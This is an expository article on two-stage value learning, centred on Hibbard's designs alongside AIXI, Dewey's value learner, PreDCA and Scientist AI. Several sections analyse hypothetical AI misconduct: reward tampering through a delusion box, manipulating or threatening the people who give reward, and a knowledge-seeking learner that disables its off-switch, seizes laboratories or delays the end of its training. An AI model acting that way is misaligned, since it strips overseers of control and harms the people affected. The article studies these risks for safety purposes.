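# Two-stage value learning: building a world model first, then finding humans and their preferences inside it

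## Universal agents, learned environment models and the reason to fix the goal last

Two-stage value learning is a way to design very capable artificial agents by setting their goal last. A system first learns a model of its environment without pursuing a goal. Then it, or a successor, looks for the people in that model, works out what they prefer, turns those preferences into a numerical goal and begins to act. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out such a design in 2012. Other researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have since approached the same task with different mathematics.

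The theory behind these designs describes idealised agents with far more computing power than any real machine. This lets researchers work out what would happen if a highly competent agent pursued a given goal, before anyone has built one.

### The agent and its environment

At each discrete time step t, an agent sends its environment an action a_t from a finite set A and receives an observation o_t from a finite set O. An observation can be a camera image, a typed sentence or a thermometer reading. The interaction history h = (a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t) is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every interaction history.

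A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, prefers utilities to rules because rules can conflict, and comparing numbers resolves the conflict. His example is a robot police officer watching a gunman take aim at a victim. The outcome scores 1.0 if nobody is shot, 0.8 if only the gunman dies and 0.2 if only the victim dies. If the robot doesn't shoot, the victim dies with probability 0.7, is wounded (worth 0.6) with probability 0.2 and escapes with probability 0.1. The expected value is 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.36. Shooting leaves the victim unhurt in 89 per cent of cases and has an expected value of 0.764, so the robot shoots.

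An agent that acts many times has to value whole futures, and for that it needs an environment model: something that gives a probability ρ(o | ha) to each possible observation o after history h and action a. Write ha for the history h followed by a, and hao for the same history followed by the observation as well. The value v of a history is then

v(h) = u(h) + γ max_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

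and the policy picks the action with the highest value:

π(h) = argmax_a v(ha).

The first line adds the utility of the present to the value of the best next action. The second averages over the environment's possible responses. The two alternate, as when a chess player considers a move, the possible replies, the best move after each reply, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies utility n steps ahead by γⁿ, which keeps the total below 1/(1 − γ) however long the future is.

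The environment model ρ and the utility function u enter these formulas separately. An agent needs both to act, but it can learn ρ from an interaction history alone, and two-stage designs depend on this.

### Solomonoff's mixture and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff's work on sequence prediction in the 1960s supplies a general recipe for ρ, which Marcus Hutter later extended to agents. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Treat every program q that takes in actions and puts out observations as a hypothesis about the environment, and give it a prior weight of 2^-|q|, where |q| is its length in bits. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

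ρ(h) = Σ 2^-|q|, summed over every q that outputs the observations in h when it receives the actions in h.

Under the universal prior, each additional bit halves a program's weight, so the agent favours simple explanations while keeping every explanation that fits. Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and they make different predictions about the next observation. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives its prediction a probability of 80 per cent. The next observation then eliminates whichever program was wrong. In the full theory, infinitely many programs always remain.

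Hutter's agent AIXI combines the mixture with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical reward. Each observation consists of ordinary information and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The utility of a history is its latest reward. With these substitutions, the three formulas above define AIXI. Hutter proved that no other agent can get more reward than AIXI in one environment without getting less in another.

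Nobody can run AIXI, because its search through programs never ends: no procedure can tell in general whether a program will ever halt. Hibbard's own designs therefore replace the mixture of programs with the single most probable finite program. AIXI also starts out knowing nothing about Earth in particular. Hibbard remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving, since even the self-driving cars of 2014 began with maps and a concept of pedestrians.

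### Why reward carries human goals badly

AIXI receives reward through the same channel as its other observations, and a capable agent in the real world will probably find ways to tamper with that channel. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalizes this possibility with a delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors and applies a function d to each observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes d itself, as part of its action, and d initially leaves observations unchanged.

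A reward-maximising agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward that it expects from honest work. Using the box is then worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would always earn the full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity overtakes the second once

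P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent switches to the box by the time P passes two thirds if its average honest reward is 0.5, or about 0.91 if that average is 0.9. Raising the honest reward therefore only postpones the switch, because Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary.

They test three other agents the same way. An agent whose goal is some pattern of observations writes that pattern directly into its own input when that is quicker than producing it by acting in the world. An agent that aims to predict its observations correctly gives itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by looking for observations that eliminate hypotheses, gains nothing lasting from observations it makes up, and it goes back to observing the world.

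A reward-maximiser that deludes itself could still be dangerous, because it has to falsify only its reward and can leave the rest of its observations intact and go on planning. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can overwrite the agent's code. They argued, for a simplified case, that the optimal reward-maximiser there behaves exactly like an agent whose sole purpose is survival. In that case, the only alternative to the agent's program is a trivial one that sets the box to output only zeros, so the agent loses its reward if it loses its own code. Such an agent would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

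Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, reached a similar conclusion without a box. He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. Designers may tie the reward to something they care about, but the agent will favour any change to its environment that brings the reward without the thing they care about. The person who gives the reward is part of that environment. Hutter himself had noted that an AIXI rewarded by people might benefit from manipulating or threatening them.

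These arguments count against using reward as the final definition of what a powerful planner should pursue. They apply to agents that predict reward and choose the action with the highest predicted reward. A system that learned its habits through reward but does not represent reward as its goal might behave quite differently, so the arguments do not rule out every practical use of reinforcement learning.

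### Utility computed from the model

People usually distinguish between being told something good and its being true. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he values their being well, which is a state of his mental model rather than something he sees. He proposed building agents the same way, using a model-based utility function, which takes the internal states of the learned environment model as its input.

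A model q that involves chance may pass through many different sequences of internal states, all consistent with the same interaction history. Write z for one such sequence and u_q(h, z) for the utility that the designers attach to it. The utility of the history is the probability-weighted sum

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

If the history makes it 90 per cent probable that the dogs are content (utility 1) and 10 per cent probable that one is ill (utility 0.3, say), then u(h) = 0.9 + 0.03 = 0.93. Suppose the agent then programs a delusion box to show contented dogs. The history h includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so it records the programming of the box. Under a model that has learned how the box works, the picture is not evidence about the dogs, so u(h) does not rise.

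Hibbard also built a small environment in which self-delusion lowers the agent's score. It has three on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly names the third. The variables run through a fixed cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a random flip at each step. An agent that replaced its observations with invented ones would miss the first flip, and the accuracy of its guesses would drift towards chance.

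This reasoning has limits, most of which Hibbard states himself. He gives worked examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. In an environment without chance, an agent that has learned the model can predict everything, so it loses nothing if it stops observing. The approach also needs an accurate model, though Hibbard replies in his short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that a bad model causes cruder disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

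A model-based function is also harder to write than a reward, because it must exist from the first time step but refers to structures in a model that the agent has not learned yet. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and searching the learned model for whatever matches them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. The forum essay *Universal agents and utility functions* also accepts the extra difficulty in exchange for safety, describing specifying a utility function as strictly harder than using reward but also strictly safer.

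### The circular difficulty

Photographs may identify a person in a model, but they don't specify what the agent should do for that person. Hibbard doubts that people could write this down, partly because of a survey of psychology by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. The survey includes an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed over the rejected photograph, and many of the men explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard also draws an analogy with machine translation, where systems that learned statistically from large bodies of text outperformed those that followed rules written by linguists. He infers that machines should likewise learn human values from people instead of relying on a written list.

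Learning human values accurately takes a very powerful learner, but such a learner can act safely only if it already has human values to act on. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012).

Separating ρ from u avoids this problem, because the powerful system can learn ρ and take no actions until someone has derived u from what it learned. Hibbard's journal article on model-based utility, also from 2012, had instead described a single agent that acts from the start. A temporary "training" utility function motivates the agent to explore, and it switches to its mature utility function at a later time step M. During the training period, it is already a powerful system acting on something other than human values.

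Dewey had answered the difficulty differently. His value learner acts from the first step and is uncertain about what to value. It holds a pool of candidate utility functions U, gives each a probability P(U | h) that shifts with the interaction history, and chooses actions by the average

u(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

Suppose a value learner must serve a guest who wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the delay from asking subtracts 0.1. Serving tea at once has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 0.9, so the value learner asks. The design's great attraction is that this behavior follows from the learner's uncertainty, without anyone having to program it.

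Dewey's agent maximises a weighted average that is itself a single fixed function of the history, so a forum discussion, *value learners and wireheading*, is misleading in one respect when it describes the agent as having a mutable value system. P(U | h) does change, and it depends on observations that the agent's own actions help to bring about. If the updating rule gives a coaxed answer as much weight as a free one, the agent can do well by coaxing the guest towards whichever drink is easier to make. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when agents that learn their values while acting have this kind of incentive. He also constructed an "indifferent" agent that lacks it, so a separate learning stage is not the only possible remedy.

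In a two-stage design, the evidence about human values is collected before the acting agent exists, so that agent cannot influence it. The drawback is that designers must decide when the evidence is good enough, whereas a value learner can seek more. Hibbard's acting agent periodically relearns its model and its utility function, which restores some of that flexibility but also some of the risk that the agent will influence the evidence.

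### Three designs

Hibbard's 2012 design has a first-stage agent, π6, that learns an environment model while separate, limited surrogate agents talk and act with people on its behalf. A second-stage agent, π_m, questions the modelled humans, combines their answers into a utility function and acts on it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2014, expands the design and renames the two agents π_model and π_act. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard found his ideas close to those in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He added that the field had largely forgotten his prize-winning 2012 paper, and he considered it a weakness that the paper did not discuss inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behaviour.

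Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) in 2022. For each hypothesis about the universe, PreDCA finds the programs that are running and picks out the agents among them. It then identifies the AI's precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, and discards the hypothesis if those precursors look wrong. Otherwise, it selects the user, infers the user's utility function and chooses a policy that serves it. PreDCA builds on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory whose hypotheses cover computations and physical states together and whose "bridge transform" determines which computations a universe executes. Learning about the world, finding the human and assisting them are logically separate steps in PreDCA, but it doesn't set a period in which the AI only learns before it starts to act.

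Jeremy Gillen and co-authors proposed a version for neural networks, also in 2022. It trains a network as a world model, locates the human inside it, extracts that human's utility function using a formal definition of agency, and only then produces a system that acts. Like Hibbard's design but unlike PreDCA, it specifies the order in which these steps happen.

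## The first stage: learning an environment model without acting

To obtain his first-stage agent, π6, Hibbard takes a complete agent and removes everything except the part that learns. The utility function, the averaging over futures and the choice of actions all go. What remains takes an interaction history h and returns a single program:

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q), where ρ(q) = 4^-|q|.

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q outputs the observations in h when it receives the actions in h, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability. The product comes from Bayes' theorem, P(q | h) = P(h | q) ρ(q) / P(h). The denominator is the same for every program, so leaving it out doesn't change which program has the highest value. So λ(h) is the most probable program given the history.

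### One finite program that involves chance

Solomonoff's mixture represents a random environment by spreading weight over many deterministic programs. Hibbard instead uses programs that have a source of random numbers and a fixed limit on memory. The memory limit removes the obstacle that makes AIXI uncomputable, because one can decide whether a program with finite memory will halt. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard narrows the class to loop programs, in which arrays have a fixed size, no function calls itself, and the number of times a loop repeats is set before it starts.

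Hibbard defends the restriction with an argument from physics. Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits of information, so a finite program could in principle describe it. Hibbard also prefers programs to tables of transition probabilities. A table needs 2^n states to match a program with n bits of memory, and it has to repeat a regularity everywhere it applies. A program can put the law of gravity in one function and call that function for every falling object. This makes the program shorter, so searching for short programs also means searching for scientific laws.

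The prior uses powers of 4 rather than 2 so that the probabilities sum to 1. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if each had a prior of 2^-n, the strings of every length would have a total probability of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. With 4^-n, the strings of length n have a total probability of 2^-n, and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … is 1. Solomonoff's theory avoids the infinite sum by using a language in which no program is the beginning of another. Hibbard's book also uses such a language and returns to 2^-|q|.

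His worked example has two possible observations, 0 and 1, and a program q that ignores the agent's actions and has no memory. At each step it outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If the observations so far are 1, 0, 1, then

P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

Suppose that q is 12 bits long, and that its rival is a 30-bit lookup table that simply stores the three observations and outputs them in order. The table reproduces the history with probability 1. The scores are

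12-bit program: 0.128 × 4^-12 ≈ 7.6 × 10^-9

30-bit table: 1 × 4^-30 ≈ 8.7 × 10^-19.

The table fits perfectly and still loses by a factor of almost nine billion.

More data can overturn a lead like this. Suppose the pattern 1, 0, 1 keeps repeating, and a 20-bit program outputs that pattern deterministically. The 12-bit program's score starts 65,536 times higher, but each run of the pattern multiplies it by 0.128 and leaves the 20-bit program's score unchanged. λ(h) switches to the 20-bit program at the 17th observation, partway through the sixth run.

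Most useful programs also have internal states that nobody observes, so P(h | q) is a sum over every sequence of states that could have produced the history. In Hibbard's second example, a program with two states can produce the observations 1, 0, 1 along two paths. One has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 and the other 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2, so P(h | q) = 0.224. In a model of the real world, a person's unspoken preferences would have to be somewhere among such states.

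### Why the search ends, and why nobody could run it

Hibbard proves that a finite computation can find λ(h). Every finite history has a lookup table that reproduces it with certainty. If the table is n bits long, its score is 4^-n, so the winning program must score at least that much. Any program longer than n bits has a prior below 4^-n, and P(h | q) is never greater than 1, so its score is also below 4^-n. The winner is therefore at most n bits long. There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so one can score them all and keep the best.

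In the example above, the 30-bit table leaves about 2.1 billion programs to try. Once the search finds the 12-bit program, even a perfect 14-bit program would score lower, so the limit falls to 13 bits, which leaves 16,382 programs.

Real histories are far longer. DeepMind's 2013 system for learning to play Atari video games worked from grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, one image takes 56,448 bits, so finding a program that stored a single image in a table would mean searching through more than 10^16,900 programs. Each further bit doubles the number. Hibbard calls the procedure impractical and values it only because it gives the theory something computable to refer to.

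For real systems, he suggests giving the programming language built-in functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes. Calling one of these functions adds to a program's length, but the function's definition does not, so the search favours programs that use existing science.

Researchers have started to learn small environment models as program code, usually written by a language model. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that infers the rules of an environment involving chance from a single episode of exploration with no set task. The paper sets aside inferring hidden states from partial observations, which a model of other people's minds requires. *CASSANDRA* (2026) also deals with chance, and notes that an earlier system, WorldCoder, assumed a deterministic environment. These systems show that people can build something like λ(h) for simple worlds, but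 they explore by acting, which π6 is not allowed to do.

### Surrogate agents

The history must still contain actions. The second-stage agent will need ρ(o | ha), the probability of each observation after each action, and a history without actions provides almost no evidence about this. If nobody has asked any questions, a program in which people answer truthfully fits the history as well as one in which they refuse to answer. The second-stage agent will also question the modelled humans through the same channel, so the model must include how people respond to it.

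Hibbard therefore has many surrogate agents act on π6's behalf. These are AI systems with roughly human-level ability, independent of π6 and of each other, that communicate with people through ordinary language and images. π6 observes the people, the conversations and the physical surroundings for a period its designers choose, then outputs λ(h).

Letting surrogates choose the actions can mislead the learner, because λ(h) treats actions as inputs that no program has to explain. Suppose the surrogates advise people to see a doctor when they sound hoarse, but the history contains only transcripts. The people who receive this advice will be ill more often than others, and the learner might select a short program in which the advice makes people ill. Recording everything the surrogates perceive would help, and so would having them choose some actions at random. A harder problem is that surrogates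 of human ability do only what such agents can do, so the model has to extrapolate when a more capable second-stage agent considers an action that no surrogate tried.

In the book, each surrogate talks to only one person and never to another surrogate. Hibbard illustrates the danger this avoids with an imaginary company called Omniscience. It gives everyone a talking electronic companion and connects all the companions to one server, which learns who influences whom, which ideas will spread and how to promote policies that favour the company. The chief executive can't understand the server's model of society, so he tells the server to maximise profits. Hibbard argues that surrogates could not pose the same threat because their limited contact prevents them from developing a model of human society.

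The restriction keeps a surrogate from mapping the relationships among millions of named people, or from trying a message on one person before using it on the next, but the surrogate would still understand a lot about society. Anyone who converses at a human level knows a great deal about how people persuade, flatter and obey each other, and a system that learned language from large bodies of text would have that knowledge before its first conversation.

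A surrogate could also harm the one person it talks to. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn that language models trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They also point to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can hurt vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. If every surrogate runs the same software, a shared bias will push the whole population in one direction, even if the surrogates never exchange messages. π6 would then record the effects of that bias as human traits.

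Hibbard calls the surrogates safe but gives no design for them, so a smaller and probably easier version of his chicken-and-egg problem remains. People can check the work of a conversation partner no smarter than themselves, and designers who distrusted every available AI system could pay human interviewers instead. But the two-stage design assumes the surrogates are safe and can't establish that itself.

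### The proposition that π6 takes no unintended action

The surrogates lack a model of society, but π6 learns one as detailed as the server's at Omniscience. π6 is safe only if it does nothing with the model except hand it over.

Some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, removing threats and gaining computing power, are useful for many different goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these steps instrumental goals, and gives the example of an AI that may destroy humanity to get more hardware for computing pi. Hibbard prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions", because in his framework the agent has no motives beyond its one utility function and takes whatever actions raise it. He states as a proposition that π6 will report λ(h) accurately and will take no unintended instrumental action.

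The proof treats π6 as if it had a utility function, the score P(h | q) ρ(q), and a single action, reporting some program q. The score depends only on h and q. The history h is complete before the search begins, so no report can change it, and a false report can score no higher than λ(h). π6 also makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report based on what people would do with it. Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious but considers it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be so subtle.

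The argument holds only if the history is fixed before the report. If designers scored π6 on how well its report predicted later events, a report that influenced those events could score higher than a more honest one. The proof also covers only a single report, because earlier reports in a series would shape the histories π6 later learns from.

The premise is that π6 does not predict the effects of its report, not that it lacks the information to do so. As Hibbard points out, the history may well contain enough information to foresee how people will use λ(h). The model λ(h) can itself make such predictions, but π6 reports it without using it to predict anything after the end of the history.

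Hibbard's proposition also assumes that the computation has no physical side effects, though he does not mention this premise. A search takes time and runs on physical machines, so an agent that wanted λ(h) computed would, like Bostrom's pi calculator, have a reason to seize hardware and finish sooner. Hibbard's talk of an implicit utility function invites this reading. His proposition holds if π6 is only a calculation that works through a list of programs, because such a calculation has no option to get more hardware. An engineer who lets a slow search rent extra processors gives it that option. The calculation also has to run the candidate programs to score them, so the premise fails if a program with agents inside it can affect the world while it runs.

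Even if all its premises hold, the proposition covers only how π6 chooses its report, not the effects of that report. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system that only answers questions still affects the world, because its users act on the answers. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard (2012) sends π6's report to a system that simulates proposed AI designs so that people can inspect the futures those designs would aim for. He thinks the greatest risk with this system is that its users may be tempted to modify it to act in the real world on their behalf. A detailed model of human society would also be valuable to governments and advertisers, even if no second-stage agent ever used it.

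### The same idea for trained networks

Hibbard's proposition applies to an exact search. Real systems are usually neural networks, and training only moves a network towards the best answer. The network could end up at a slightly wrong answer that happens to be harmful. Researchers also worry about inner optimisers, which are unintended goal-directed processes that form inside a network.

Bengio and colleagues address this case with a design called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability of statements about the world. The Predictor's training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that it depends on a fixed dataset and a prior, and never on what happens after anyone uses the predictions. Researchers may add the observed effects of predictions to the data for a future training run, but not to the current one. This is Hibbard's fixed history in another form,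 but his ban on prediction is stricter than necessary. The Predictor may forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as training never favours a Predictor because of those consequences.

Since training is inexact, the safety argument has to count the bad outcomes. Call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, with a filter that blocks answers it judges harmful, would still carry more than a set level of risk. Bengio and colleagues prove under stated assumptions that

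probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with about the same training error, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and they expect C to be modest because training gives no signal that points towards harm. They give arguments for both expectations but have not measured R or C. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

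Current AI models would not qualify because, according to *AI Safety* (2026), developers reward frontier models for the effects of what they say. Replacing π6 with an ordinary chatbot would remove the protection of the fixed history.

### Keeping one model and discarding the rest

Hibbard's λ(h) is a single program chosen by Occam's razor alone, whereas a mixture follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that agrees with the evidence. Hibbard also gives a formula for a mixture of finite programs, ρ(h) = Σ_q P(h | q) 2^-|q|, an infinite sum that a finite computation can approximate to any desired accuracy. He still uses the single program, and he asserts in his 2012 paper that in a finite environment agents based on it are as optimal as agents based on Solomonoff's mixture.

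That may be true in the long run, but the single program can take far longer to predict accurately. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, bound the total expected squared error in a learner's predicted probabilities over all time. If the true environment has prior weight w, the total is at most ln(1/w) for a mixture, while the bound for the single best program is of the order of 1/w. A 12-bit program with Hibbard's prior has w = 4^-12, so the limits are about 17 for the mixture and about 17 million for the single program. These are worst-case limits for learners that only predict and whose hypotheses include the true environment.

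A version of one of their examples shows how a single model can go so wrong. A machine has worked every day so far. Under one hypothesis it will work for ever, and under 999 others it will fail for good on day 1, day 2 and so on up to day 999. All have equal weight, so on the first morning the mixture gives failure a probability of 0.1 per cent. The single-model learner has to pick one of the tied hypotheses. If it always picks the remaining one with the earliest failure, and the machine keeps working, it predicts a breakdown with certainty on 999 mornings in a row and is wrong every time.

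Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, show that the gap remains even when every hypothesis is a biased coin, like Hibbard's program with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A single model's predictions still converge to the truth eventually. Machine learning practitioners often accept the same trade-off when they train one network with a penalty for complexity and predict with that network alone.

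For learning about people, the main loss is the record of doubt about which program is right. A single program can still hold some doubt as probabilities over its internal states, such as a 40 per cent chance that someone who says she is fine does not mean it. Dewey's value learner asked its guest about tea and coffee because it had kept both possibilities open. If the guest prefers tea in one program and coffee in a slightly less probable one, λ(h) contains only the preference for tea, and an agent that relies on it has no reason to ask.

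The most probable program, λ(h), may not be the true one either, even after a very long history. Hibbard shows that the two come to behave alike if each settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting and if the actions are effectively random. Surrogates don't act at random, and an environment with two alternative, irreversible outcomes fails the condition about states. Programs that behave alike can also differ internally. If a shorter program makes exactly the same predictions as the true one, λ(h) will never be the true one, however much data arrives. This matters because a model-based utility function depends on internal states as well as predictions, and the shorter program may have no part that corresponds to the person whose preferences the designers want to find.

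## What goes wrong if the first stage acts

Hibbard keeps his first-stage agent passive for safety, but passivity makes it harder to learn what actions do. In his earlier design, the learner ran its own experiments. He illustrated that design with the small world of three on-off variables in which an agent loses points by deluding itself. The example also shows why a learner needs somebody to act.

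### Trying the delusion box

Call the three variables s, r and v. At each step they change as follows:

s_t = r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1} with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise

r_t = s_{t−1}

v_t = r_{t−1}

Here "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The agent receives two observations, o and p, and controls four on-off actions. Action a is its guess at r, which it never sees. The other three, b, c and d, make up the delusion box. When b is 0, o equals s and p equals v, so the agent sees the true values. When b is 1, o equals c and p equals d, so the agent sees values it chose itself.

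If the agent leaves b at 0, the pair (o, p) repeats the seven-step cycle 10, 00, 11, 10, 11, 01, 01, except for occasional random flips and periods when all three variables stay at 0. In each cycle, 10 is followed once by 00 and once by 11, so the current pair doesn't determine the next one. The next pair must also depend on some unseen variable.

An agent that never touched b could explain its whole history with one hidden variable, r, and use the observations o and p to store the rest of the sequence. This model fits as well as the true one and is shorter. But it has no delusion box, and it doesn't distinguish what the agent sees from what is there.

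Now suppose the agent sets b to 1 for three steps, feeds itself zeros, and sets b back to 0. There is a 97 per cent chance that no flip occurs in those three steps. If none does, the cycle resumes where it would have been without the interruption. The zeros would have erased part of the sequence if it had been stored in o and p, so the agent can infer that it is stored elsewhere in the world, in at least three variables. Hibbard wrote a short program to try every equally simple set of rules for these variables, and only the true set produced the seven-step cycle.

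The experiment matters later, when the agent starts to pursue its real goal. Under the shorter model, b has no effect, so the agent has no reason to keep it at 0. If it set b to 1, it would mistake its own invented values for observations of the world. Hibbard's proof that the agent leaves the delusion box alone assumes a model that the agent could learn only from a history in which somebody had used the box.

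A few trials may not be enough, because the flips can coincide with something irrelevant. If the agent sets a to 1 half the time, there is a one in eight chance that the first three flips all happen when a is 1, and the agent may conclude that a causes them. For ten flips, which take about a thousand steps, the chance is about one in a thousand.

These experiments are harmless because the agent's actions don't affect s, r or v. A learner in the real world would also have to learn what happens when somebody cuts off a power supply or lies to a patient.

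### A learner that seeks knowledge

Hibbard suggests in his book that the temporary goal for training could be that of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility function is

u(h) = −ρ(h),

and it counts only the utility of the history m steps ahead. Since ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit, the agent does best when its observations eliminate as much weight as possible. Suppose four deterministic programs remain, each with a weight of 0.1. An action whose result all four predict alike leaves a utility of −0.4. If the programs split two against two, the result will eliminate two of them and leave −0.2. If all four disagree, it will leave −0.1, so the agent chooses that action.

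When chance plays a part, a history can be improbable simply because it is noisy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a closely related agent, which seeks entropy, gets distracted by noise. Such an agent might toss a coin for ever. An information-seeking agent avoids this by valuing only information gain, which *AIXIjs* (2017) defines as the fall in the agent's uncertainty about its environment after an observation. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) says that this agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. A second-stage agent needs its model to make these predictions, since it compares many actions and performs only one.

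An agent that seeks knowledge still benefits from more resources and time. Suppose the learner looks ten days ahead and can run one yes-or-no experiment a day, each halving the remaining weight and providing one bit of information. Left alone, it gains ten bits. If its designers plan to switch it off after five days, it expects only five bits, but it can get eight by spending two days disabling the switch. If nobody plans to switch it off, it could spend two days seizing a second laboratory and then run two experiments a day, gaining sixteen bits. Its utility function includes no penalty for taking the laboratory from the people using it. People are also hard to predict, so experiments on them would be informative, which gives a knowledge-seeker a reason to interfere with them that Bostrom's pi calculator lacks.

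A learner that understood its own program might also resist the end of its training. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions, and this agent is due to lose its own at step M. Hibbard's agent always looks m steps ahead, so near the end of training it plans for a time after the switch. He also suggests letting the agent set M by checking how accurately its model predicts. A knowledge-seeking agent could then delay the switch by keeping its surroundings unpredictable. Designers could remove this motive by making M a fixed date and having the agent ignore everything after it, but the agent could still gain by seizing laboratories before that date.

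These risks arise only if the learner plans well and has something to seize. An agent in an environment of just three on-off variables is harmless whatever its goal. But the first stage of Hibbard's later design must learn a detailed model of human society, and a system that can do that could probably also plan well if given a goal.

### What an action reveals and what it causes

A passive learner avoids these dangers, but it can mistake the reason someone acted for a result of the action, as with the hoarse people advised to see a doctor. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this mistake with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The learner sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew.

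The location of the prize is a hidden common cause, since it determines both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. Seeing the expert open box 1 reveals that the prize is there:

P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1.

If the learner opens box 1 itself, without knowing anything, its choice reveals nothing about the location:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The notation do(…) marks an intervention, an action that somebody sets from outside and that therefore carries no information about its usual causes.

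Hibbard's rule for choosing a model, λ(h), gets this case wrong, and more data makes the error worse. Suppose the expert stands in for a surrogate agent and finds the prize 20 times out of 20. The true program places the prize at random, so it gives each observation a probability of ½ and all 20 together a probability of 2^-20. A false program that puts a prize in whichever box anyone opens gives them a probability of 1. Under Hibbard's prior of 4^-|q|, λ(h) selects the false program unless it is at least ten bits longer than the true one, and every two further episodes raise that threshold by one bit.

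The rule goes wrong because it treats the expert's actions as inputs, which is correct only for an agent's own actions. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) argues that another agent's actions belong among the learner's observations, so a program should have to predict them too. In the case of the boxes, the true program now includes an expert who knows where the prize is. This program gives each opening a probability of ½ and the prize that follows a probability of 1. The false program includes an expert who picks boxes arbitrarily, and it assigns the same probabilities. Both score 2^-20, so the true program can compete again, but only length can decide between them.

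Watching the expert for longer will never show which program is true. Ortega and colleagues stress that this kind of problem persists even when the data include every possible sequence of events, and that a learner needs assumptions about the hidden causes to get further. If the learner also hears someone tell the expert where the prize is, the expert's action gives it no further information about the prize's location. Otherwise, somebody has to open a box without knowing what is inside. The false program predicts a prize every time, so the first frog rules it out, and the chance that ten random openings all reveal prizes is 1 in 1,024.

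Ortega's 2026 paper makes the general point that what an agent can learn depends on which actions it performs. Designers can have surrogates act at random when handling boxes or choosing topics of conversation, but they can hardly do this with surgery.

A second-stage agent that takes over a model of this kind has to treat the actions as its own. Ortega and colleagues tested what happens otherwise with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert picked the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program that was given these figures, but not told which machine was best, imitated the expert for 20 rounds. In two of the three runs in which it counted its own choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled mostly on a wrong one.

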